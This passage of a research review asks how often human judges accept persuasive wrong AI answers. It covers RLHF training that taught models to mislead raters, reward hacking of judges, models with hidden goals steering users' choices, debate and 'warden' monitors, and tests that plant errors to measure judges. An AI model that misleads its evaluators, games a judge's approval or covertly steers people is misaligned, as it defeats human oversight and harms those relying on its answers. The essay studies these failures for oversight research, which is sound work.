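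Even before training, the reading judges had an error rate above 40 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between two answers. Groups of three to five people had produced the answer key without a time limit, so the questions were within people's ability, but three minutes was too little time to answer them reliably.

### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of its findings. They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. They report that they corrected the problems in one setting, reran the experiment and did not reproduce the original result. They accept the general claim that training on human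 feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. Wen has defended the original set-up as realistic.

Even if Chandna and colleagues are right, people in a hurry accepted between 48 and 70 per cent of wrong answers from models trained in this way. Their result would cast doubt on whether ordinary RLHF produces such models, though one failed replication doesn't settle that for the other two settings. As a useful check, the researchers in the original study also rewarded models for being correct. Those models became more accurate, and misled judges far less often when they were wrong.

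### Persuaders assigned to right and wrong answers

The quiz study by Liu and colleagues avoids the dispute about training because the researchers told the persuader which answer to argue for. Each of the 888 quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions on subjects such as trivia and future events. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a paid person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers and were not allowed to search the web. Those who chatted with a persuader knew only that its advice might or might not help.

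In a second experiment, the persuader was DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and some of the questions were different. The table shows the percentage of questions that quiz takers answered correctly.

| Persuader | Working alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid people | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 |
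| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3 | 83.6 | 57.8 |

Claude helped people more than human persuaders did when it argued for the right answer, and misled them more when it argued for the wrong one. Whether arguing for the truth gave Claude an advantage depends on the measure. People working alone had odds of about 2.4 to 1 of being right. Claude roughly doubled those odds when it argued for the right answer and roughly halved them when it argued for the wrong one, so by this measure it was about equally persuasive either way. Paid human persuaders were also about equally persuasive either way, but their effects were smaller. DeepSeek lowered the odds more when it argued for the wrong answer than it raised them when it argued for the right one.

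By a second measure, Claude was better at correcting people than at misleading them. Overall, it corrected about 41 per cent of the answers that people would otherwise have got wrong, and spoiled about 22 per cent of those they would have got right. But many people who would have been right presumably knew the answer already, so their resistance shows that knowledge protects people, not that they can spot a bad argument on an unfamiliar subject.

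Quiz takers learned to distrust the AI. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders in getting people to choose its assigned answer, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After a quiz taker stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, Claude succeeded with that person 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. People who resist once may be more sceptical to begin with, but human persuaders saw no similar drop.

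This learning depended on Claude being wrong about half the time, so people would probably learn much more slowly from an AI that is rarely wrong.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied scalable oversight, meaning methods to help people supervise AI on tasks they can't check unaided. Participants knew that the AI was usually right. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban, so most participants knew little about these subjects.

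In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for three and wrong for one. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. On average, participants were right 55 per cent of the time before the conversations and 71 per cent afterwards. They would have reached 75 per cent by accepting all of the model's direct answers.

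In the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, participants reached the right answer 72 times. In 20 of those cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from what the model told them. So participants accepted about 62 per cent of the wrong answers, counting the few who remained undecided as accepting. The overall accuracy implies that they agreed with about 82 per cent of the model's right answers. Wrong answers therefore made up about 20 per cent of the answers they accepted, compared with 25 per cent of all the answers they judged.

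Reading arguments for both sides did not significantly improve overall accuracy. It did help when the model's direct answer was wrong, according to an unplanned analysis. It also made people less inclined to follow the model in general. Participants who had read both arguments scored 73 per cent, not significantly different from the model, while those who had not scored 69 per cent, significantly below it.

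The second study gave judges more time and better resources. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer to each question, which was right for 36 of them, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using any other AI. Half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. This group was right 73 per cent of the time and the others 74 per cent, so the suggestions did not help.

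Specialists who reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39 per cent were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. An AI that can't identify its own errors may not be much help to people trying to find them. In the first group of participants, those who received the suggestions did slightly worse than those who didn't, perhaps because following them left less time for their own ideas.

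### Confidence that rises with research

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. One participant concluded that the AI must be correct after finding nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. This counts against the hope that judges will be hard to mislead when they have money at stake, which Mercier's account supports.

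A judge can reason correctly and still become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose an answer makes five claims. If the answer is right, all five are true, and if it is wrong, one is false. A judge who starts out 75 per cent confident, checks three claims at random and finds them all true should become 88 per cent confident. If the answer is wrong, the judge has a 60 per cent chance of finding the false claim and rejecting the answer, so an ideal judge's average confidence in wrong answers would fall from 75 to about 35 per cent.

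In the experiment, participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that they gave too much weight to not finding an error. The evidence is limited because GPT-4 got only 12 questions wrong, and online sources may have been unusually misleading about some of them. Participants moved less toward GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they could still tell the two apart to some extent.

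Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and were right 73 per cent of the time. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 for those who saw the AI's answers. Two scored 90 and 88 per cent, better than all 106 people in the main study, while another two scored 50 and 58. Ten people are too few to be sure, but this is what we would expect if seeing the AI's answer helps weak judges and holds back strong ones, because judges who defer to an AI all end up about as accurate as it is.

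### Deference that looks like oversight

Deference can also make a team of people and AI look better at checking than it is. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who could chat with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. The experimenters had suggested that this was partly because people cross-examined the model. But on factual questions, participants were most accurate when they did not talk to the model at all. They sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one.

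Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that talking to the model made people less accurate. It does suggest a simpler explanation for people's success: they answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. Suppose a person knows the answer to 30 per cent of questions, and the model is right about 70 per cent of the rest. Together they will get 79 per cent right, even if the person never evaluates an argument.

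This advantage disappears once the model has all of the person's knowledge. A developer who measured oversight by the team's accuracy would then discover that the person had never been checking the model's work. The same experiment included a reading test where accuracy was unrelated to the length of the conversation, so deference may not explain the team's success there.

### True claims that support a false conclusion

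Conspiracy theories provide another test of whether truth helps a persuader. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, extended their conspiracy experiments to ordinary models with safeguards in place. In total, 3,996 Americans each discussed a theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Fact-checking software rated 91 per cent of the theories false and 2 per cent true, so an AI arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for a falsehood.

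The table shows how far belief moved in the AI's assigned direction, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary version | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

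When GPT-4o was free to lie, its average effect was about the same whether it argued for or against a person's theory. But very large changes of mind were more common towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it. The study had no group that discussed a neutral topic, because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in such groups.

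GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and usually argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14 points among people assigned to hear arguments in favour. The other three newer models usually complied, and their shares of false claims did not predict how persuasive they were. Fact-checking software rated 89 per cent of Gemini's claims for the theories false, compared with 41 per cent of Claude's, yet Claude shifted people's beliefs more. Three models are too few to establish a pattern.

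Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories, but about as effective as before at arguing against them. In about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not try to, and often argued against it instead. When it did promote a theory, it still had 64 per cent of the ordinary version's effect, which it achieved by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Costello and colleagues call this paltering.

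Paltering is a serious problem for human judges because they can't detect it by checking individual claims. The rater who confirmed clause 12 of the lease learned nothing about clause 31. Judges have to ask what the AI left out, which usually requires knowing the subject or reading the whole document.

People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whether it argued for or against the theories, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Distrust therefore seems to make people resist true arguments as well as false ones. People's ratings of the AI also did not reliably indicate whether its arguments were false. In the first two experiments, participants thought the arguments for the theories were better than those against them, but across all four experiments combined, the AI that argued against the theories received higher overall ratings.

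People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theories cut the share of people who would publicly support one by 24 percentage points. Arguments in favour from Claude and Grok raised it by only about 9 points, which could have been chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to share something that might be false. If so, judges who have to sign and defend a verdict might be more cautious than anonymous raters. But these participants didn't publish anything, and nobody has shown that this caution extends to grading AI output.

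### Length, confidence and popularity

If judges can't easily assess an argument, its style may influence them more. Wen and colleagues cite research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. They also describe a model that was trained on votes from a question-and-answer website and learned to write longer, lower-quality answers.

In the quiz study, Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while human persuaders wrote 14. Longer arguments tended to be more successful, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Liu and colleagues accounted for other features. Words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", still predicted success. Claude used more of these words than people did, and fewer phrases such as "maybe". The researchers did not vary these words at random, so something else associated with certainty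 may be what persuades people. DeepSeek used such words even more than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

Public comparisons of models are especially vulnerable to this problem. Wen and colleagues say the voters are often untrained, anonymous people who spend perhaps a minute on each comparison. Chatbot Arena's operators now adjust their rankings for answer length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text, because these affect votes. This is a sensible correction for style, but it cannot identify a wrong answer that is short and plain.

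OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how users' approval can mislead a developer. Explaining what went wrong, OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. Small trials suggested that users liked the new version, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to users' reactions and released the update, then withdrew it within days.

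This is evidence that popularity can conceal a fault, but it doesn't show how often people accept wrong answers. Users were reacting to how the model treated them, and many may have been able to spot a factual error. The quick reversal shows that public complaints can correct some mistakes in evaluation. Complaints work best for faults people can see, such as excessive praise, and would be much less likely to expose a subtle error in a safety analysis.

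### Judges with more expertise

These experiments provide little evidence about how well specialists judge AI in their own fields. The programming judges were the closest to specialists, since all of them had experience with Python, and they still accepted 48 per cent of the trained model's faulty programs. They seem to have been somewhat cautious, because training the model mainly increased the number of faulty programs they accepted with 75 per cent confidence, not with complete confidence. But they were students with ten minutes each, and the result comes from the training that Chandna and colleagues criticised.

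Recchia and colleagues accept that confirmation bias may be weaker when judges are experts. A surgeon who reads a wrong answer about surgery may remember a fact that contradicts it, while a layperson has to work out what to search for. Expertise would help less on a new research question, where the specialist doesn't know the answer either. A fair test of experts would give them hours instead of minutes, use recent problems with known solutions, and include wrong answers that other specialists had already mistaken for correct.

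### Wrong acceptance as models improve

The clearest evidence that stronger models make judges less accurate comes from experiments by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, which Recchia and colleagues summarise. A single AI adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and were therefore less accurate. This shows that models can get better at defending assigned falsehoods as their general ability improves. The experiments leave open whether a stronger model's own mistakes are also harder to catch, because a model that has made an honest mistake may argue differently from one that knows the right answer and hides it.

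The conspiracy experiments had similar results. When arguing for conspiracy theories, the ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 12 points, and three newer models raised it by 16 to 23. When arguing against them, GPT-4o lowered belief by 13 points, and the newer models lowered it by 17 to 25. On average, the newer models were more persuasive in both directions, with no clear sign that falsehood gained more than truth. The comparison is rough because the researchers recruited the participants separately and changed parts of the procedure. GPT-5.2 shows that a more capable model may be less likely to try to mislead people, regardless of its ability to do so.

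Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made people accept wrong answers more often without making the models much better at the tasks. This is an effect of training, so it can't be extrapolated to more capable models. The wrong-acceptance rates from the other experiments don't form a trend either, because each experiment used different questions and gave judges different amounts of time. It is well established that people often accept persuasive wrong answers, but there is only limited evidence that they do so more often as models improve, most of it from models that researchers told to mislead.

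Judges could accept a larger share of a model's wrong answers and still accept fewer wrong answers in total, if the model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose an older model is wrong on 25 of 100 questions and judges accept 60 per cent of those wrong answers, while a newer model is wrong on only 5 and judges accept 90 per cent. The number of accepted wrong answers falls from 15 to between 4 and 5. That is a clear improvement for most everyday uses. When one mistake could be catastrophic, it matters more that judges now catch only one error in ten, and that they have more reason than before to trust the model.

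## How far to rely on human judges as AI grows more persuasive

People who agree that judges sometimes approve persuasive wrong answers still disagree about what developers should do. Some would give human approval less weight now, while others would wait until tests show that judges fail too often. A third group thinks judges mainly need more knowledge and time.

### Three positions on human approval

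The case for relying less on human approval now is that nobody may notice when it stops working. Judges cannot report errors they have missed, so a developer who waits for them to do so will keep training on their ratings. This premise comes from Bowkis and colleagues, who argued that evidence of safety can mislead even without sabotage. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) concludes that overseeing AI beyond human comprehension will depend less on the judge's scrutiny than on the design of the process. It proposes that AI systems stop trying to win the judge over and instead reduce their disagreements to simpler points that the judge can verify. A person could still decide those points, so oversight would still use human approval but rely on it less.

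Recchia and colleagues take the second position, which is to keep human judges and act on measured error. They want researchers to test whether an oversight method withstands judges' biases, whether it beats simply accepting the model's answers, and whether it still works with harder questions and better models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) proposes auditing AI judges in a similar way before anyone relies on them. The best argument for this position is that whatever replaces human judges will also make mistakes, and a developer who has measured neither set of errors can't know which is better.

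The same work by Recchia and colleagues also supports the view that judges' expertise, time and deference to the AI matter more than its persuasiveness. Their participants questioned a model that had no hidden goal, and still did worse than they would have by accepting all its answers. They cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI, which found that the combination typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task, but better than either alone when the people were better. Hugo Mercier's account of vigilance also supports this view, since people can check a claim only against what they know. If this is right, developers should hire specialists and give them enough time, and making a model less eloquent would achieve little. This extends the views of Recchia and Mercier, neither of whom has said that persuasion is secondary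 for people who grade AI.

### Why a persuasive opponent might help

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, assuming that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In the lease example, an adviser who wants the rater to believe that the tenant can leave early will quote only clause 12. An opponent who wants to win will quote clause 31, and the rater then has to read only one more clause.

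A judge who checks only some of an answer's claims may miss a false one, but an opponent who knows which claim is false can also point the judge to it. A wrong answer becomes harder to defend as the opponent gets better at finding and explaining flaws, so the persuasive skill that misleads a judge when only one side argues could help the judge when both sides argue.

Debate can fail if neither debater can find the flaw in a long argument, or if the judge doesn't recognise the flaw when the opponent explains it. Two copies of one model may also share a mistake, and then neither will point it out.

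### Debate experiments

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had AI systems debate questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Software marked the quotations that matched the story. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing, AI judges became more accurate. Using the same method to make a single adviser more persuasive made the judges less accurate.

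Much of the benefit may have come from the quotations. In earlier research, people who could read the stories answered about 89 per cent of such questions correctly, almost the same share as people who judged a debate without reading them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested nine tasks with AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), and found that debate beat a single assigned adviser on all of them. But debate was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and giving the judge the text worked better still. On mathematics, coding and logic, the advantage over the judge alone was small or absent.

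Two later studies used people as judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the subject and half were sceptical. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three messages of at most 100 words each.

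The table shows the percentage of correct judgements before and after judges heard the AI. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the first figure is the score of judges who had no help. In all three studies, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Study and judges | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60 → 78 | 60 → 88 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 48 → 54 | 48 → 76 |
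| Rahman and colleagues, people | 61.4 → 60.0 | 63.2 → 70.1 |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 51.3 → 48.8 | 41.3 → 57.6 |

Rahman and colleagues also published enough detail to calculate how often judges accepted wrong answers. When a single adviser was wrong, judges ended up agreeing with it in 63 per cent of sessions (144 of 230). In the debates, the wrong side won 30 per cent of the time. Adding an opponent therefore cut the rate by about half, but judges also accepted fewer right answers, 70 per cent in the debates compared with 84 per cent with a single adviser.

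Which method makes judges more accurate depends on how often the adviser is right. At the same acceptance rates, judges with a single adviser would match debate's accuracy if the adviser was right about 70 per cent of the time. If it was right 90 per cent of the time, they would score 79 per cent, nine points better than with debate. A developer who wants the most correct verdicts on ordinary questions may therefore do better without debate, while one who mainly needs to catch rare errors should prefer it. But judges might treat a usually reliable adviser differently, and nobody has run this comparison with people.

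The improvement Carro and colleagues found is encouraging, but the judges' final accuracy is less so. The reported percentages imply that only 92 people judged the basic debates, so the 95 per cent interval around their score of 57.6 per cent runs from about 47 to 68. They may have done no better than chance even after the debate. They also started ten points below the people who heard a single adviser, which left them more room to improve.

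Combining several judges' verdicts helped. When the researchers grouped judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting judges discuss the question after a debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after. Of the judges who were at least 75 per cent confident after a debate, 74 per cent were right, compared with 61 per cent of all judges. A developer could therefore accept confident verdicts and check the others for longer, although at that rate about a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong.

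Replacing people with AI judges is not a simple solution. In the same study, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. When panels made up of copies of one model discussed a debate, copies in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. On panels of different models, those in the minority gave up a wrong answer more often.

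### Rhetoric in debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent protects judges from rhetoric. In the study, 369 people read a debate about a detective story and decided who was guilty. In most debates, the researchers had one side use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early emphasis on favourable information. That side accused the culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

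The devices moved verdicts toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (interval 2.9 to 14.2). Extra length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one device. The average effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge.

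Presentation changed verdicts even though the facts of each story stayed the same and a rival was there to answer, which is evidence against treating persuasion as secondary. This result doesn't show that rhetoric favours falsehood, because the devices could help either side. If training taught both debaters the same devices, the effects might partly cancel out, but nobody has tested this with human judges.

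### Training with an opponent

Most debate experiments use finished models, so they can't show what happens when a model learns from the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its answers. Without a critic to argue against each solution, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy began to fall. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one.

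In preliminary runs, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms until it was winning on almost every question, because the judge favoured long messages. A 150-word limit stopped this. The researchers think exploiting the judge is probably the normal result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

A critic also has to know more than the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles. In three pairs, adding a critic cut the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points without making it reject many more right ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge often summarised the criticism instead of checking it. One criticism gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. They therefore propose an audit before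 a critic is used, to test whether it judges answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks its criticism. Five pairs are too few to establish the rule, and all the judges were AI systems.

### A second model that advises the user

A developer could also help the listener rather than change the persuader. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, had 120 people chat with an AI while making decisions such as which job candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In half the conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and sent them private warnings but could not block anything.

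People made the choice the AI was secretly steering them toward 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. The warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a weaker model than the Gemini 3 Flash it was watching, so it did not have to be as capable as the persuader to reduce its influence. The reduction was clear in three of the four kinds of decision. In the fourth, hiring, it was 19 points and could have been due to chance.

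These participants could see the candidates' profiles and the funds' payoff probabilities, so a lack of information does not fully explain their choices. But the study had no group that decided without AI, and some people would have chosen badly on their own, so the 65.4 per cent includes some mistakes that the AI did not cause.

The warden also reduced the share of people who made the appropriate choice when the AI had no hidden goal, by 8.6 percentage points. If all bad decisions are equally harmful, a warden that prevents 35 bad decisions per 100 dishonest conversations and causes 8.6 per 100 honest ones is worthwhile only when at least a fifth of conversations are dishonest. If only one in a hundred is dishonest, successful manipulation would have to do about 24 times as much harm as a false alarm for the warden to be worthwhile. That may well be true of a request for access to someone's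 files, but probably not of most shopping advice. The calculation somewhat overstates the warden's harm, because some people who refused full access to a folder offered the AI a sensible alternative, such as the specific files it needed.

The study tested decisions rather than grading, and the researchers did not train the persuader to get past the warden. A warden that looks for manipulation might also miss an honest mistake. Using a warden to protect people who rate or audit AI is a reasonable idea, but the evidence that it would work for them is still indirect.

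### Shorter messages, plainer style and second judgements

Capping the length and speed of an AI's messages removed its lead over coached debaters in the experiments on policy opinions. No experiment has varied length alone to test whether a cap would help judges reject wrong answers. The successful debates with human judges did use word limits, among other features, and a limit on the critic stabilised training in the mathematics experiment. But a cap can also remove the sentence that would have exposed a mistake, and a short answer can mislead by leaving something out. Kenton, Janzer and their co-authors warn that their limit may keep the critic from explaining an objection clearly.

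Removing rhetorical style is also untested. It could plausibly help, since the detective study showed that adding rhetoric to one side changes verdicts. However, some of the researchers' additions changed the substance of the arguments. The longer arguments included an extra supporting reason, and a fallacy would survive a rewrite in plain words because the fault is in the reasoning. An editing model could remove jargon fairly safely, but it would have to judge the argument before it could remove a fallacy. Developers could test plain rewrites by showing one group of judges the original explanations and another group the plain versions, then comparing how many right and wrong answers each group accepted.

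Asking judges to rate an answer a second time, after a delay, might help because persuasion fades. Most of AI's effect on policy opinions faded within months. But few developers can wait that long for a rating, and a judge who waits may forget the evidence as well as the rhetoric. Nobody has tested whether a second judgement a day or a week later catches more wrong answers.

Asking judges for their own answer first is quicker, but it did not prevent deference in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues. Participants recorded a guess and their confidence in it before talking to the model, yet still accepted most of its wrong answers. A fresh judge who sees the question and the evidence but not the model's explanation may give a better second opinion, because they don't have to disregard an explanation they have already read. In Recchia's second experiment, the small group who never saw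 the AI's answers did about as well as those who did, so this approach deserves a larger trial.

### Replacing opinion with checks

The evidence favours checking answers directly when developers can. In the mathematics experiment, training on correct answers gave a peak accuracy of 77.3 per cent, compared with 74.7 per cent for debate. Debate closed a little under half of the gap in accuracy between training on the judge's approval alone and training on correct answers.

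Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar difference with much smaller models. Training on AI judges' approval did not detectably improve the models' accuracy at school mathematics. Training on correct answers raised the accuracy of the larger of the two models by 5.4 percentage points but made no clear difference to the smaller one.

Even a test that checks a model's work against the world can be too narrow. Wen and colleagues rewarded their programming model for passing two easy tests, which covered too little of what a working program has to do. A model that learns to satisfy an incomplete test can produce failures that look convincing, just as a model that learns to satisfy a person can.

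Many important questions have no answer key, but developers can sometimes split them into parts they can check, as *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* recommends. An auditor could verify that a safety test ran, that its results match the logs and that a second team can reproduce them. Someone would still have to decide whether those results show that the system is safe to release. Developers would also need separate evidence that training a model on checkable questions makes it truthful about uncheckable ones.

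### Testing judges with planted errors

A developer can measure how often judges accept wrong answers by mixing known wrong answers into their ordinary work. The judges should not know which answers are tests. The developer also has to include known right answers, because otherwise a judge who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Suppose judges review 300 planted wrong answers and accept none. That doesn't prove their wrong-acceptance rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the judgements are independent, the chance of rejecting all 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

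p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent.

A judge who accepts half a per cent of errors would still have a 22 per cent chance of catching all 300. If the judges accept one of the 300 errors, the upper bound on their true acceptance rate rises to 1.6 per cent, and if they accept five, it rises to 3.5 per cent.

The bound applies only to the kind of error in the test. A test with 300 misquoted clauses does not measure how often judges miss an omitted clause. If the developer plants 150 of each and judges catch them all, the bound for each kind is about 2 per cent. The bound also depends on the number of different errors. Showing 30 errors to ten judges each also produces 300 judgements, but if each error fools either every judge or none, they provide only as much information as 30 judgements of different errors, and the bound is 9.5 per cent.

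The test result also applies only to the model that defended the errors. If employees write both the wrong answers and the explanations, the test measures how persuasive the employees are. The model that the judges will oversee should therefore write the explanations and be told to defend the wrong answers as well as it can. Even then, the test may be too easy, because mistakes that survive training on judges' ratings may be harder to catch than planted ones. Developers can partly correct for this by using real mistakes that earlier judges accepted and specialists later discovered.

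On difficult work, accepting even 1 per cent of wrong answers can be too much. If 95 of every 100 answers are wrong, and judges accept 1 per cent of the wrong ones and 90 per cent of the right ones, about 17 per cent of the approved answers will be wrong. The developer has to account for this when choosing the acceptable rate, and should choose it before seeing the results.

### When to test again

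A judge's measured error rate goes out of date as the model it judges changes. In Wang's experiment, one of the strongest AI judges accepted 16 per cent of a small model's wrong answers before the model was trained. After the model had been trained for a little over 100 rounds to win that judge's approval, the unchanged judge accepted 47 per cent. Someone relying on the first figure would then have underestimated the error rate by about two-thirds.

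A trend helps a developer decide how soon to repeat the test. Let U be the upper bound on the rate from the latest test, T the highest rate the developer will tolerate, and r the fastest plausible rise in the rate per model update. The developer must test again within (T − U) / r updates. If U is 1 per cent, T is 4 per cent and r is 1.5 percentage points, the developer must test again within two updates.

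When deciding how soon to test judges again, the developer should assume the fastest plausible rise in the share of errors they accept, because the most likely rise is hard to estimate. If judges accept two of 300 errors in one test and five of 300 in the next, the measured share rises by one percentage point, but chance could easily produce that difference. Forecasts of persuasiveness also diverge widely after a few years. Testing too early wastes some of the judges' time, while testing too late may mean training on errors that nobody caught.

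The same rise sets the safety margin. A developer who tests after every update and sets a limit of 4 per cent should continue only if the latest upper bound is at most 2.5 per cent, which leaves room for a rise of 1.5 points before the next result. In a test with 300 planted errors, judges who accept two still pass, because the upper bound is 2.1 per cent. If they accept three, the bound is just over 2.5 per cent, and the developer should get better judges, add other checks or stop relying on the judges' approval for that task until a new test succeeds.

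The developer shouldn't skip the test because the trend looks reassuring. A forecast based on computing power would have missed the jump in persuasiveness that came with one update to GPT-4o. The developer should therefore test immediately after changing the training method, moving to a new subject or hiring a new group of judges, even if the schedule allows a later test.

If a model is trained directly on judges' approval, any schedule that ties testing of the judges to model updates could be too slow. Wang's strong judge went from accepting 16 per cent of wrong answers to about 41 per cent in about 49 rounds, or half a percentage point per round. At that rate, a three-point margin would be gone in six rounds. Human judges and larger models may behave quite differently, but no developer could test people every six rounds to find out. A practical alternative is to keep a separate group of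 judges whose ratings are never used in training, and to pause training at fixed points to test them on the model's latest work.

Tests with planted errors also can't justify relying on judges when even a very rare mistake would be unacceptable. To show with 95 per cent confidence that judges accept fewer than one wrong answer in 1,000, a developer would need them to reject about 3,000 planted errors without missing any. At 20 minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours, which is feasible for a large company. If each judgement is a week-long safety review, the same test would take one specialist more than 60 years. When deciding whether to release a potentially catastrophic system, the developer can still treat a judge's objection as a reason to stop, but should not proceed on a judge's approval without other evidence.
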